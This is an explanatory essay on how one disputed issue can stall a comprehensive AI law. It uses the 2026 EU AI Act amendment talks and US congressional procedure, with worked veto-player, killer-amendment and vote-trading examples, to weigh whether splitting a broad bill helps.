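# How one disputed issue can stall a comprehensive AI law, and whether splitting the law helps

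## What comprehensive AI laws contain and how they are passed

A comprehensive AI law is a single statute that covers many uses, actors and risks of artificial intelligence. The European Union enacted the first, the AI Act, in 2024, and legislators in several other countries have drafted broad bills. Such a law sets rules on dozens of issues, from police use of facial recognition to the paperwork for medical devices. Legislators hold the final vote on the whole text, so a dispute over one issue can delay the rules on all the others.

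On 28 April 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council, where the governments of the member states vote on EU laws, met in Brussels to finish a package of amendments to the AI Act. They already agreed on its main item, which was to postpone the Act's strictest duties to December 2027 and, for AI built into regulated products, to August 2028. But the talks ended after twelve hours without a deal. Bracy reported in *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* that the sticking point was how far the safety laws for products such as medical devices and toys, rather than the AI Act, should govern the AI inside them. Table.Media's *AI omnibus* (2026) also lists the details of a ban on apps that make fake nude pictures among the contested points. The negotiators reached a deal on 7 May after a second long session, according to Bracy's *EU agrees to amend AI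 Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*.

A bill containing only the postponement might have passed without that delay. But the members of Parliament who wanted different product rules would have lost their best leverage, so they might well have rejected it. Whether splitting a broad AI law helps depends on which of these effects is stronger.

### The usual parts, with the EU AI Act as the example

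The EU AI Act has 113 articles in thirteen chapters. It regulates AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities (European Parliamentary Research Service, *AI Act*, 2025).

The first type of provision is an outright ban. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring, untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. The ninth, added by the 2026 amendments, took effect in December 2026 and covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

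High-risk systems take up far more of the text. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component, such as the AI in a surgical robot, of a product regulated under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act. It can also be high-risk because people use it in one of the eight sensitive areas of Annex III, which include hiring, education and access to essential services such as credit. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must have a risk management system in place, record logs, control the quality of its data and arrange for human oversight, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The provider must also register the system in an EU database and supply instructions to the organisations that will use it. Safety provisions are duties like these, along with testing, incident reporting and audits, that are meant to prevent serious harm from AI.

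The Act imposes few duties below the high-risk level. A chatbot's provider must make sure people know they are talking to a machine, and deepfakes need a label. The Act imposes no duties on the remaining systems, which an estimate from the time of the proposal put at 85% of the total.

The chapter on general-purpose AI models works differently, because it places duties on a model's maker regardless of how the model is eventually used. These models, often called foundation models, are large AI models that can serve many purposes, such as the ones behind chatbots. Parliament and the Council added the chapter during negotiations on the Commission's 2021 proposal. *Article 53* (European Commission edition) requires makers to keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training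 content. Makers of models that carry what the Act calls systemic risk must also run adversarial tests, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity, according to Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024).

The Act therefore covers only a small part of copyright and leaves the copyright rules themselves to other laws. The policy must respect the reservations of rights that authors and publishers can declare under a 2019 copyright directive, and the summary gives them some idea of what a model was trained on.

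Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* lists the maximum fines: €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for a banned practice, €15 million or 3% for breaches of most other duties, and €7.5 million or 1% for misleading information. Makers of general-purpose models face fines of up to €15 million or 3%. People affected by an AI system may complain to a market surveillance authority and, for systems under Annex III, obtain an explanation of an individual decision. A broad law also has to divide the work between regulators. In the EU, national authorities supervise most AI systems and the Commission supervises general-purpose models.

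One usual part is missing. Liability rules decide who pays when an AI system has caused damage, and the AI Act has none.

### Modular and sectoral drafting

The EU put liability into its own bill, an example of modular drafting, which divides the contents of a broad law into separate bills that can pass or fail on their own. The Commission proposed the AI liability directive in September 2022. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, courts would have presumed a causal link that victims otherwise struggle to prove, unless the defendant rebutted it, and could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. Parliament suspended work on the bill until the AI Act had passed. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the bill, citing "No foreseeable agreement" (quoted in IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive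 from consideration*), and it formally did so that October.

The AI Act survived the loss of its companion bill on liability, which is the appeal of splitting a law into separate bills. But the two bills were never fully separate, because Parliament held one back to wait for the other. We also can't tell from this single case whether liability rules inside the AI Act would have passed with it or caused it to fail.

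Legislatures can also divide AI law by sector. A sectoral law regulates AI in only one field, such as medical devices, hiring or machinery, and may cover duties, enforcement and liability together for that field. A legislature could combine the two methods, for instance with a narrow bill on testing AI in medical devices.

In practice, comprehensive and sectoral laws differ in degree. The AI Act's high-risk rules for products apply together with the sectoral product safety laws in Section A of Annex I. Since the 2026 amendments, the Commission may also limit particular requirements of the Act where one of those laws gives equivalent protection, as recital 5 of the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains.

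How far to go in that direction is still disputed. The German manufacturer Siemens wanted an end to "double regulation". Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's leading negotiators on AI, objected that a complete shift would break the framework into "twelve separate compliance logics", as quoted by Bracy. Michael McNamara, Parliament's lead negotiator on the amendments, agreed that overlapping rules are hard to manage but feared that the shift could be "deregulatory rather than simplifying", according to The Next Web's *EU and Parliament fail to agree on AI Act changes* (2026).

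### How the EU adopts a law

Nearly every EU law begins as a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive. Parliament and the Council may ask for a proposal, but the Commission decides whether to make one. Both then examine the text and may amend it. The law passes only if they agree on the same wording, according to the Council of the EU's *The ordinary legislative procedure*.

In Parliament, a lead committee appoints a rapporteur, the member who drafts the report and later leads the negotiating team. The other political groups appoint shadow rapporteurs to represent them. At first reading, the full Parliament decides by a simple majority of votes cast, according to the European Parliament's *The Ordinary Legislative Procedure*.

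In the Council, working parties of national experts review the technical details and the member states' ambassadors handle political disputes. The Council may then adopt a "general approach", which gives Parliament an idea of the governments' position. To pass a law, the Council needs a qualified majority, which the Council of the EU's *Qualified majority* defines as at least 15 of the 27 member states voting in favour and representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Any thirteen states can therefore block a law, however small they are, and four can block it if they hold more than 35% of the population between them. An abstention counts as a vote against, so undecided governments can help block a law by abstaining.

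Parliament and the Council could send a text back and forth for up to three readings, but they usually avoid this through trilogues, closed negotiations in which representatives of Parliament, the Council and the Commission settle the text. Del Monte (2025), in *Understanding trilogue*, reports 973 such meetings in the 2019 to 2024 parliamentary term, when 86% of proposals passed at first reading. A trilogue deal is provisional until the full Parliament and the Council formally approve it. Members of Parliament can still propose amendments before the public vote, but a successful one would send the negotiators back to the Council, so the package is hard to take apart at that stage. Most deals pass without substantial change.

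The first reading has no time limit, so a bill can stall there for years without anyone voting it down. At second reading, each institution has three months, which it can extend by one. Parliament then needs an absolute majority of its members, 361 of 720, to amend or reject the Council's position.

The AI Act took a little over three years to pass. The Commission proposed it in April 2021. According to European Sources Online, the Council adopted its general approach on 6 December 2022, Parliament adopted its negotiating position on 14 June 2023, and the two reached an informal agreement on 9 December 2023. The formal votes followed on 13 March and 21 May 2024, and the Act appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July. More than half of that time passed before Parliament and the Council began negotiating from settled positions.

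### How the United States adopts a federal law

Any member of Congress can introduce a bill, so a member can split a broad proposal into several smaller bills without anyone's permission. In the EU, the Commission would normally have to make the separate proposals.

A committee of the House of Representatives or the Senate usually considers a bill first, and many bills go no further. Party leaders typically plan which of the rest reach the floor. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes this path from committee to floor to president but notes that many bills do not follow it. Both chambers must pass identical text, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Legislative Process on the House Floor* (2018) explains. If the second chamber changes the bill, the chambers either exchange amendments or appoint a conference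 committee to negotiate a compromise.

The Senate has a hurdle that the House does not. On most questions, no Senate rule lets a simple majority end debate and move to a final vote, so opponents can delay a bill indefinitely, a tactic called the filibuster. Senators can end a filibuster through cloture, a vote to limit debate. According to the Congressional Research Service, cloture usually takes three-fifths of the Senate, or 60 of 100 senators, so 41 senators can block most bills.

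The president can then sign the bill or veto it. Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, according to ProQuest's *Glossary*. If the president does nothing for ten days, not counting Sundays, the bill becomes law without a signature, provided Congress is still in session.

### Terms for blocking, trading and splitting

A veto player is a person or body that must agree before a law can change. In the EU, the veto players are the Parliament and the Council, as well as the Commission at the start of the process, because it has the right to propose laws. In the US, they are the House, the Senate and, unless Congress overrides a veto, the president. A large enough minority, such as 41 US senators or a blocking group of EU governments, can also block a law in practice. A disputed issue is a question in a bill on which those who can block the bill disagree.

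What negotiators can hope to gain by blocking a bill depends on the reversion point, the law that applies if they reach no agreement. For a new bill, this is usually existing law. The reversion point was less comfortable in the April 2026 talks, because without a deal the AI Act's original timetable would have held and the high-risk duties would have begun to apply on 2 August 2026. In the US, state laws remain in force if Congress passes no AI law. Many federal proposals would displace state law with federal law, which is known as preemption.

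Issue linkage means making agreement on one question depend on agreement on another. A logroll is an exchange of support in which each side accepts something it dislikes to gain something it values more. Suppose one party wants mandatory testing of AI models and another wants public money for AI research. Each proposal may lack a majority on its own, but a bill containing both may pass.

Linkage can also join unrelated matters. A rider is a provision attached to a bill on another subject because that bill is likely to pass. USAFacts' *Legislative rider definition* notes that legislators often use riders for changes that might fail as standalone bills. They prefer to attach riders to must-pass bills, which legislators feel bound to enact, such as the annual defense bill or the bills that fund the government. A rider can still be removed before the bill passes. In 2018, according to Hobnob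 Blog's *From the Congressional Glossary*, members of Congress stripped penalties on the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE from the final version of the defense bill.

Whether splitting a bill can rescue it depends mainly on the kind of issue in dispute. An issue is separable if legislators can remove it and the rest of the bill still works. The AI Act's ninth ban is a fair example, since the other eight applied for nearly two years without it. A cross-cutting issue, such as who enforces the law or which law prevails over another, arises in every part of a bill, so legislators who split the bill would face the same dispute in each piece.

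A dispute can fit more than one of these categories. In April 2026, negotiators could have postponed the deadlines without deciding how the AI Act and the product safety laws fit together, so in that sense the issue was separable. But the dispute was also about which law prevails, and by Benifei's count, a full shift to sectoral rules would have raised that question in twelve different settings.

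## How one disputed clause can block a bill that most legislators want

A legislator who likes most of a bill but hates one clause has only one vote on final passage, and it depends on whether they prefer the whole bill to the reversion point, the law that would apply if the bill failed. Every veto player makes the same comparison, and the bill passes only if all of them prefer it.

In *Veto Players*, Tsebelis (2002) built a theory of political institutions on this logic. Its central concept is the winset, the set of outcomes that every veto player prefers to the status quo. The winset tends to be small when a country has many veto players, when their views are far apart and when each is internally united. When it is small, major changes to the law are impossible. The theory is mostly about whole political systems, but the same reasoning applies to a single bill.

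### A worked example

Suppose two veto players, A and B, must both agree to an AI bill. The bill contains safety provisions, which A values at +4 and B at +2, and it must also settle one disputed issue. Existing law is worth zero to both. Settling the issue A's way is worth +3 to A and −5 to B, while settling it B's way is worth −6 to A and +3 to B.

| Bill | Value to A | Value to B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
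| Safety provisions, issue settled A's way | 4 + 3 = 7 | 2 − 5 = −3 | B vetoes |
| Safety provisions, issue settled B's way | 4 − 6 = −2 | 2 + 3 = 5 | A vetoes |
| Safety provisions alone | 4 | 2 | Passes |

Both players want the safety provisions, and neither gets them as long as the disputed issue stays in the bill.

B vetoes A's version because B would lose 5 on the disputed issue and gain only 2 from the safety provisions. If B valued those provisions at 6, B would accept A's version for a net gain of 1, even though the two sides would still disagree on the issue. So one clause can more easily block a bill that everyone supports mildly than one that everyone badly wants.

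A compromise could also work. If a halfway settlement gave each player the average of its payoffs from the two extremes, it would lower A's payoff by 1.5 and B's by 1. The full bill would then be worth 2.5 to A and 1 to B, so it would pass, although both would still prefer to leave the issue out.

The last row of the table applies only if the disputed issue can be separated from the rest of the bill. If the issue affects many parts of the bill, as preemption often does, the players are left with the first two rows or a compromise.

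### Who makes the offer, and what happens if it fails

Negotiators don't always drop a disputed issue, even when the safety provisions would pass without it. Whether they do can depend on who writes the proposal. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) studied local referendums in which an official, such as a school superintendent, proposes a budget and voters can only accept or reject it. They called the official the agenda setter and assumed that the setter wants to spend as much as possible.

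Suppose that the decisive voter wants the schools to have $10 million and dislikes overspending and underspending equally. If a "no" vote leaves the schools with $8 million, this voter will approve anything up to $12 million. If a "no" vote leaves them with nothing, the voter will approve up to $20 million. Romer and Rosenthal proved more generally that, as long as the fallback budget is below what the median voter wants, lowering it never reduces and often raises the budget that the setter can get approved. They suggested checking this in Oregon, where the amount that a school district could spend without a vote depended on its tax base in 1916. Other things being equal, their model predicts higher spending today in districts that had a small base then.

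The same reasoning applies to the AI bill. If A writes the proposal and existing law is worth zero to both players, A can't pass its full version, worth 7 to A, because B would veto it. The most A can get is the safety provisions alone, worth 4 to A. If existing law gets worse, so that failing to agree is worth −4 to each player, B will accept A's full version, since −3 is better than −4. If B wrote the proposal instead, A would accept B's version at −2 for the same reason.

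A therefore has a motive to keep the issue in the bill if A expects delay to hurt B. Romer and Rosenthal assume that the setter knows everyone's preferences, but real negotiators have to guess, so A might also hold out because A wrongly believes B values the safety provisions at +6. Or A may have promised supporters never to accept a bill without the clause. In each case, A and B can go years without a law even though a bill they both prefer to no law is available.

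### Why a majority may not be enough

In the US Congress, B need not be a party leader or a president. Krehbiel, in *Pivotal Politics* (1998), argues that the decisive vote on a bill is usually the one that ends a filibuster or overrides a veto, not the one that completes a simple majority. The legislators who cast those votes are the pivots. If existing policy lies between the left and right pivots, the right pivot will oppose moving it left and the left pivot will oppose moving it right. This range is the gridlock interval, and a bill to change a policy inside it fails even if most legislators support the change.

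A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare uses family leave as an example. The median legislator wants to change the policy, but the president will veto the change. Overriding the veto takes a two-thirds vote, and existing policy lies between the positions of the median legislator and the legislator whose vote would complete the two-thirds. That legislator therefore sides with the president, and the policy stays the same. The lecture concludes that moderate policies are the hardest to change.

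A disputed clause can therefore block a bill without turning a majority against it, because losing the pivotal 60th senator is enough. If that senator values the safety provisions at +2 and the disputed clause at −5, the bill has a net value of −3 to them and fails in the Senate, even if the 59 supporters barely care about the clause.

### Killer amendments and the 1956 school aid bill

Opponents of a popular bill can try to block it by proposing an amendment that many of its supporters like but others can't accept, and then voting against the amended bill. Political scientists call this a killer amendment. *In Search of Killer Amendments in the Modern Congress* (Finocchiaro and Jenkins, 2006) sets three conditions for one: the original bill would have beaten existing law in a vote, the amended bill beats the original, and existing law beats the amended bill.

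The best-known example is a 1956 bill in the US House of Representatives that would have provided $1.6 billion to build 300,000 schoolrooms. Adam Clayton Powell, a Black Democrat from New York, proposed denying the money to any state that did not comply with the decisions of the Supreme Court, which had ruled against school segregation two years earlier. On 5 July the House adopted Powell's amendment by 225 votes to 192, according to Voteview's *84th Congress > House > Vote 122*. It then rejected the amended bill by 224 to 194.

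The political scientist William Riker explained the defeat by dividing the House into three groups. *Parsing the Paradoxical Nature of Politics* (Academe Blog, 2013) retells his account. Simplified, the groups' preferences were as follows.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Democrats | Aid with the amendment | Aid without it | No bill |
| Southern Democrats | Aid without the amendment | No bill | Aid with it |
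| Republicans | No bill | Aid with the amendment | Aid without it |

Any two of the three groups formed a majority. Northern and southern Democrats could have passed the original bill, but northern Democrats and Republicans voted to amend it. Southern Democrats and Republicans then defeated the amended bill, leaving northern Democrats with the outcome they liked least.

They could have avoided this by voting against an amendment they agreed with. Supporters of a bill can always defeat a killer amendment this way if they know what will follow, so it is puzzling that any succeed. One possible explanation is that legislators don't know how the others will vote, though Finocchiaro and Jenkins doubt that this matters much in Congress, because party leaders and senior colleagues spread the information. They put more weight on the voters at home. A northern Democrat's vote against the Powell amendment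 would have seemed to favour segregated schools, and it would have been hard to explain to voters that he was protecting the bill from a procedural trap.

Riker's account depends on the claim that a majority supported the original bill, but the House never voted on it. That week, Time attributed the defeat both to the split among Democrats over race and to conservative Republicans' opposition to any federal aid to schools. If the Republican opposition was strong enough, the bill would have failed even without Powell's amendment. Krehbiel and Douglas Rivers questioned Riker's account in 1990, and Mackie (2003), in *Assuming irrational actors*, builds on their version to challenge it. The main doubt is whether most southern Democrats ever supported the bill.

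Later evidence on that point comes from a 2003 study by Lawrence Evans and colleagues, which Finocchiaro and Jenkins cite. Evans and his colleagues found party officials' counts of likely votes on the unamended bill, which showed enough southern Democrats in favour or leaning that way for it to pass easily. The counts are good evidence for Riker because the officials made them to predict the result and had little reason to overstate the bill's support, although members who lean yes don't always vote that way.

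### How often it happens

Until the late 1990s, research on killer amendments consisted mostly of individual stories like this one. Wilkerson (1999), in *"Killer" Amendments in Congress*, examined 76 amendments from 1993 to 1996 that members of Congress had described as killers. He traced what happened to each bill and compared legislators' votes with their usual ideological positions to see whether they were voting strategically. He could not attribute any bill's defeat to one of these amendments.

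Wilkerson also found very little strategic voting. If the amendments had seriously threatened the bills, many of the bills' supporters should have voted against amendments they liked in order to save the bills. The rarity of such votes suggests that most of the alleged killer amendments posed little threat. Members of Congress may call an amendment a killer just because they want colleagues to vote against it.

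Jenkins and Munger (2003), in *Investigating the Incidence of Killer Amendments in Congress*, asked why any killer amendments succeed. They added two cases from the period after the American Civil War to the three that other scholars had identified. All five amendments concerned race. Jenkins and Munger argue that such amendments can succeed because voters care strongly about race and can easily understand a vote on it, which makes it too politically risky for legislators to vote strategically.

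One of the new cases, a bill to fund the College of William and Mary, is unusual because the House voted on the original version two months after a race-based amendment had killed the bill. Most other cases lack such a vote, so scholars have to infer whether the original would have passed.

Finocchiaro and Jenkins then searched the House record from 1953 to 2004 and found 134 measures that the House had defeated in a recorded final vote. The House had amended only 26 of these by recorded vote before defeating them. Finocchiaro and Jenkins removed six because the voting patterns didn't fit the idea that the amendment had brought a second line of conflict into the debate. They then compared the coalitions on the amendment and on the final bill, which left eight. After reading press reports and the debates, they judged that at most five amendments, including Powell's, had likely killed their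 bills. Those bills make up fewer than 4% of the defeated measures.

Two of the likely cases that Finocchiaro and Jenkins identify resemble arguments over broad AI bills. In 1974, members of the Democratic majority in the House added two amendments on sugar workers' wages to a bill on sugar subsidies. The chair of the Agriculture Committee warned colleagues not to turn a sugar programme into a welfare programme. A number of Republicans refused to support the amended bill, and it failed by 209 votes to 175. In 1983, an amendment to a spending bill barred the use of federal health benefits for most abortions. Some liberal Democrats who would otherwise have voted for the bill withdrew their support, and it failed too. Finocchiaro and Jenkins think the sponsors of the abortion amendment may have been more interested in changing the policy than in killing the bill.

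These counts weaken the popular idea that opponents can easily defeat a bill with one clever clause, but they don't cover every way one issue can block a law. Finocchiaro and Jenkins could count only amendments that reached a recorded vote, and until the early 1970s House rules prevented recorded votes at the stage where members debated most amendments. They also point out that leaders may keep a bill off the floor because they fear a killer amendment, and the data omit such bills.

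School aid is an example. In May 1960 the House again adopted a Powell amendment, by 218 votes to 181 according to Voteview's *86th Congress > House > Vote 136*, and this time passed the amended bill. Under the counting rule above, this was not a killer amendment, because the House had not defeated the bill. But Time's *The Congress Sad Little Session* (1960) reported that the amendment would have set off a filibuster by southern senators. John F. Kennedy, then a senator, had allies on the House committee that controlled the bill's next step. Trying to drop the amendment would have angered Black voters, so he let the bill die without a vote.

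The studies offer little evidence about disputes that have been in a bill from the start, as opposed to those introduced by a floor amendment. Comprehensive AI laws usually face the first kind. Long negotiations give the parties time to learn each other's limits and remove a clause that would defeat the bill. If they still can't agree on a separable issue after months of talks, someone probably cares more about that issue than about the rest of the bill, or is hoping for a better offer later. The issue may also be a cover for other objections.

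The killer amendments that did succeed suggest that the AI disputes most dangerous to a bill in a floor vote are those voters easily understand. Few voters will punish a legislator over how the AI Act fits with machinery law, so legislators are free to compromise on it. A vote on sexual deepfakes or children's use of chatbots is much easier to understand, and a tactical vote on it would be harder to defend. No study of killer amendments appears to have tested this on AI bills.

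### Telling a real obstacle from a pretext

When a bill stalls, news reports usually name a sticking point, and the people who identify it often have their own reasons for doing so. An opponent of AI regulation may complain about one badly drafted clause rather than admit to opposing safety testing. Supporters may blame a single clause because doing so implies that the rest of the bill is popular.

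It is hard to tell whether a veto player who objects to one clause wants the rest of the bill. Suppose another veto player, C, takes B's place in the worked example. C has the same views as B on the disputed issue but values the safety provisions at −1. Both B and C would veto A's version, and both could truthfully say that they object to A's clause, even though B wants a safety law and C doesn't.

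Ganghof (2003), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, notes that political scientists can't observe what veto players want and have to infer it from their behaviour, which is what they are trying to explain. The argument can easily become circular. For example, a researcher might say that a party blocked a bill because it hated one clause, when the only evidence that it hated the clause is that it blocked the bill. Ganghof warns that a researcher with enough freedom in choosing the players and their preferences can nearly always construct a veto explanation. In one case, the British government made concessions on a pension reform although it was powerful enough to act alone. A scholar explained this by treating parts of the government as separate veto players, but ministers may simply have learned that their first plan would cost too much.

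A better test is whether the bill moves once negotiators remove or settle the disputed issue. It should count as moving if it reaches a formal step that it had failed to reach before, such as a committee vote or a deal between chambers. In the example, B would accept the safety provisions alone at +2, while C would still refuse at −1 and would have to find another objection.

Removing the disputed issue from the bill is a better test of whether it is C's only objection than settling it in C's favour. If A gave way completely, C would gain 3 on the disputed issue and lose 1 on the safety provisions, so it would accept the bill even though it would reject the safety provisions on their own.

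During a 1961 debate on school aid, one US senator said the question to ask about an anti-segregation amendment was "if the amendment is agreed to, will the bill ever become law?", according to the Congressional Record. The senator quoted Powell, who by then chaired the House education committee, explaining why he had declined to offer the amendment that bore his name: "I am confident it will kill this legislation."

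Powell's decision removed the dispute over segregation, but the bill still died in the House Rules Committee, where aid to Catholic schools had become the main obstacle. So by 1961 segregation was not the only thing holding up school aid, even if it had been decisive in 1956. Some people blamed congressional procedure for the repeated defeats, but a reviewer in The New York Review of Books later doubted that procedure alone, rather than the lack of a majority, had defeated school aid.

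Congress finally passed broad federal school aid in 1965, a year after the Civil Rights Act had settled the dispute over segregation by banning racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. But the 1964 elections had also given the Democrats a much larger majority, and the new bill handled church schools differently. The case is therefore not a clear success for the test, because nobody can say how much the separate settlement on segregation helped the bill pass.

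If a bill moves within days after the disputed issue is settled, and little else has changed, that issue was probably a real obstacle. The EU's negotiators reached their deal on the AI Act amendments nine days after talks had failed over product rules, which is too short a time for an election or a change of government to explain it. The approaching August deadline may still have pushed them to settle. If a bill stays stuck after the issue is settled, new complaints from the same people suggest that they opposed the whole bill, while complaints from others suggest that it had more than one disputed issue.

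The people who now object may also be former supporters. The clause that B hated may have been A's main reason for backing the bill, so negotiators who remove the clause to win B's vote can lose A's.

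## When linking issues helps a bill and when it hurts

In the earlier logrolling example, A wants mandatory AI testing (issue X) and B wants public research money (issue Y). Each dislikes the other's proposal, and each can veto any bill.

| Bill | Value to A | Value to B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| X alone | 5 | −2 | B vetoes |
| Y alone | −2 | 5 | A vetoes |
| X and Y together | 5 − 2 = 3 | −2 + 5 = 3 | Passes |

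If this bill were split, neither half would pass. Passing testing (X) first and research spending (Y) later would work only if B trusted A, because once testing was law, A would have no reason to accept spending it dislikes. B can foresee this and would veto X. Voting on both together avoids this problem because neither player can get its own half and then abandon the deal.

The exchange works because A and B care most about different issues. If B lost 6 from testing instead of 2, the package would be worth −1 to B, and B would veto it too.

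Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, used the economics of exchange to examine how linking issues could help countries reach more mutually beneficial agreements. They also observed that most well-publicised linkage proposals seemed to be attempts by countries to use a dominant position or a veto on one issue to gain advantages on others.

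Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, treated adding and removing issues as moves in a negotiation. These moves can create or enlarge the zone of possible agreement, the set of deals that every party prefers to no deal. They can also shrink or destroy it, or let a powerful party gain at another's expense. Adding Y to X creates such a zone, but adding a disputed issue to popular safety provisions can destroy one, as when A and B each vetoed the other's version of the safety bill. Sebenius also warned that changing the list of issues can bring unintended complexity and unforeseen connections. Negotiating more issues also takes more effort, a point Tollison and Willett made too, according to Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*.

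### Holding a popular provision hostage

In a second version of the bill with safety provisions and one disputed issue, A values the safety provisions at +7 instead of +4, and B still values them at +2.

| Bill | Value to A | Value to B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety provisions, issue settled A's way | 7 + 3 = 10 | 2 − 5 = −3 | B vetoes |
| Safety provisions, issue settled B's way | 7 − 6 = 1 | 2 + 3 = 5 | Better than no law for both |
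| Safety provisions alone | 7 | 2 | Better than no law for both |

A would have vetoed B's version at +4 but now prefers it to no law. B gains 5 from that version and only 2 from a safety-only bill, so B refuses the split, even though both players would prefer the safety-only bill to existing law. One player's strong support for a bill therefore lets other veto players demand more for their consent.

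B's refusal is partly a bluff. If A could make one final offer, A would propose the safety provisions alone and B would accept, since 2 is better than nothing. But legislators can usually reintroduce a bill, so B may expect A to come back with a better offer. Waiting also hurts A more, because the safety provisions are worth 7 to A and only 2 to B. A may still hold out, perhaps for fear that giving in would invite the same demand on the next bill, and then neither player gets the safety provisions that both want.

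Trading testing for research money raises the players' combined gain from 0 to 6. Adding B's clause to the safety provisions lowers the combined gain from 9 to 6, because A loses 6 on the disputed issue and B gains only 3. These sums are valid only if A's and B's values are on the same scale, which is hard to establish in politics.

It can be hard to tell a hostage-taker from someone seeking compensation for a real concession. According to Penguin Companion to European Union's *Linkage*, the French government said in 1992 that it would accept extra seats in the European Parliament for Germany and other member states only if Strasbourg became the Parliament's official seat. If French ministers disliked giving Germany more seats, they were asking for compensation; otherwise, they were using their veto to win something else.

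### Trades that leave everyone worse off

A deal between two players can also hurt a third. In 1973 William Riker, who had studied the school aid vote, and Steven Brams published an example in which such losses wipe out everyone's gains. *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?* (Casella and Macé, 2020) goes through the example step by step.

Three legislators vote by majority on six proposals. Each legislator values two of the proposals at +3, two at +2 and two at −4, and each proposal has two supporters and one opponent. If nobody trades votes, all six pass and every legislator gains 2 overall.

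Legislator 2 mildly supports proposal P and strongly opposes proposal Q, while legislator 3 strongly opposes P and mildly supports Q. They agree to vote against both proposals, which defeats them. Each gives up a proposal worth 2 and avoids one worth −4, for a net gain of 2. Legislator 1, who valued each proposal at +3, loses 6. Legislators 1 and 2 then make a similar trade on two other proposals, and legislators 1 and 3 make one on the last two.

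| Stage | Legislator 1 | Legislator 2 | Legislator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trades, six proposals pass | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| After 2 and 3 trade, four pass | −4 | 4 | 4 |
| After 1 and 2 trade, two pass | −2 | 6 | −2 |
| After 1 and 3 trade, none passes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both traders gain from every trade, yet all three legislators end up with 0 instead of 2. So vote trading can't be assumed to make people better off, which Casella and Macé count among the few undisputed conclusions in the field.

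If all three legislators could trade together, they could undo all their trades and return to 2 each, although they would then be tempted to make the same trades again. Alessandra Casella and Thomas Palfrey showed in 2019 that, when groups of any size can trade, some sequence of trades always leads to an outcome that no group can improve for all its members. Such an outcome can still leave one legislator much worse off. If legislators 2 and 3 had made a second deal on two more proposals after their first, trading could have stopped there, with 5 for each of them and −8 for legislator 1.

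Foresight doesn't reliably help either. When Casella and Palfrey modelled traders who look ahead to the end of the sequence of trades, they found cases in which the traders could not reach a stable outcome. In their laboratory experiment, trading stopped at a stable point more than two-thirds of the time. But many trades had no effect on any result, perhaps because participants were collecting spare votes, as a precaution, on the proposals they cared about.

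Riker and Brams assumed majority voting, but Uslaner and Davis (1975), in *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, found that a similar paradox holds under unanimity. A single vote on a whole package protects veto players better than a series of trades, because each can compare the package with existing law and refuse it. People without a veto lack this protection, so two parties could agree on an AI law that places most of its burdens on small companies or on the people whose data the systems use.

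Splitting a bill doesn't prevent this kind of harm, because whoever controls the agenda can choose how to split it. Casella and Macé describe a 2017 model by Odilon Câmara and Jon Eguia, in which three legislators face three issues. Each issue is worth 3 to a different legislator and −2 to each of the other two. All three issues fail if the legislators vote on them separately. A bill containing all three is worth −1 to each legislator, so it also fails.

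The agenda setter can nevertheless get everything passed by cutting each issue in half and pairing halves of different issues in three bills. Each bill is worth 0.5 to two legislators and −2 to the third, so it passes by two votes to one. Together the three bills enact the package that all three legislators would have rejected, and each legislator loses 1. This works only under majority rule, since a legislator with a veto would block the bill worth −2 to them.

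### Settling issues one by one or all at once

Negotiators who have agreed on most of a bill can pass the agreed parts now or wait until they have settled the rest. Economists study this choice with models in which two players take turns making offers and delay makes any deal worth less to them. Inderst's *Multi-Issue Bargaining with Endogenous Agenda* found that the timing of the issues affects the result even when the players are extremely patient. If players can choose the agenda for unrelated issues, Inderst expects them mostly to bargain over packages, though the model also allows considerable delay.

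Lang and Rosenthal (2001), in *Bargaining Piecemeal or All at Once?*, concluded that in realistic settings it sometimes makes sense to offer a deal on only some of the issues, and that a rule requiring every offer to cover all the issues can harm one or both players. This is compatible with Inderst's result, since players who usually prefer packages may still benefit from being free to make a smaller deal. A comprehensive bill restricts that freedom, because a chapter that negotiators settle early has to wait for the others unless someone moves it into a separate bill.

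*The Game of Negotiations* gives practical arguments for and against putting partial agreements into effect before the rest is settled. Supporters point out that a few open issues can otherwise hold up many settled ones. Opponents want negotiators to be able to reopen a settled issue and offer a new concession on it in return for agreement on a harder one, which they say speeds up the talks.

A partial deal gains more the longer the remaining dispute would last. Suppose the safety provisions are worth 4 a year to A and 2 a year to B once in force, and the disputed issue takes two years to settle. Passing the safety provisions first would then gain 8 for A and 4 for B. The same approach would gain nothing for testing and research money, because neither can pass first.

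A partial deal can also leave the disputed issue unsettled, since the players may have nothing left to trade for it. That does little harm if existing law on the issue is tolerable, but more if the missing clause was supposed to decide which regulator enforces the new safety duties.

Legislators who expect to work together for years can sometimes trade support across separate votes, because those who break a promise can expect to lose support later. In theory, this works if they are patient enough. But when Urs Fischbacher and Simeon Schudy tested it in the laboratory, participants cooperated only in part, according to Casella and Macé. The participants voted on issues in sequence, with every vote on record, and approved the early issues more often than the later ones. If legislatures behave the same way, legislators who agree to have their part of a divided bill voted on last risk not getting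 the support they were promised.

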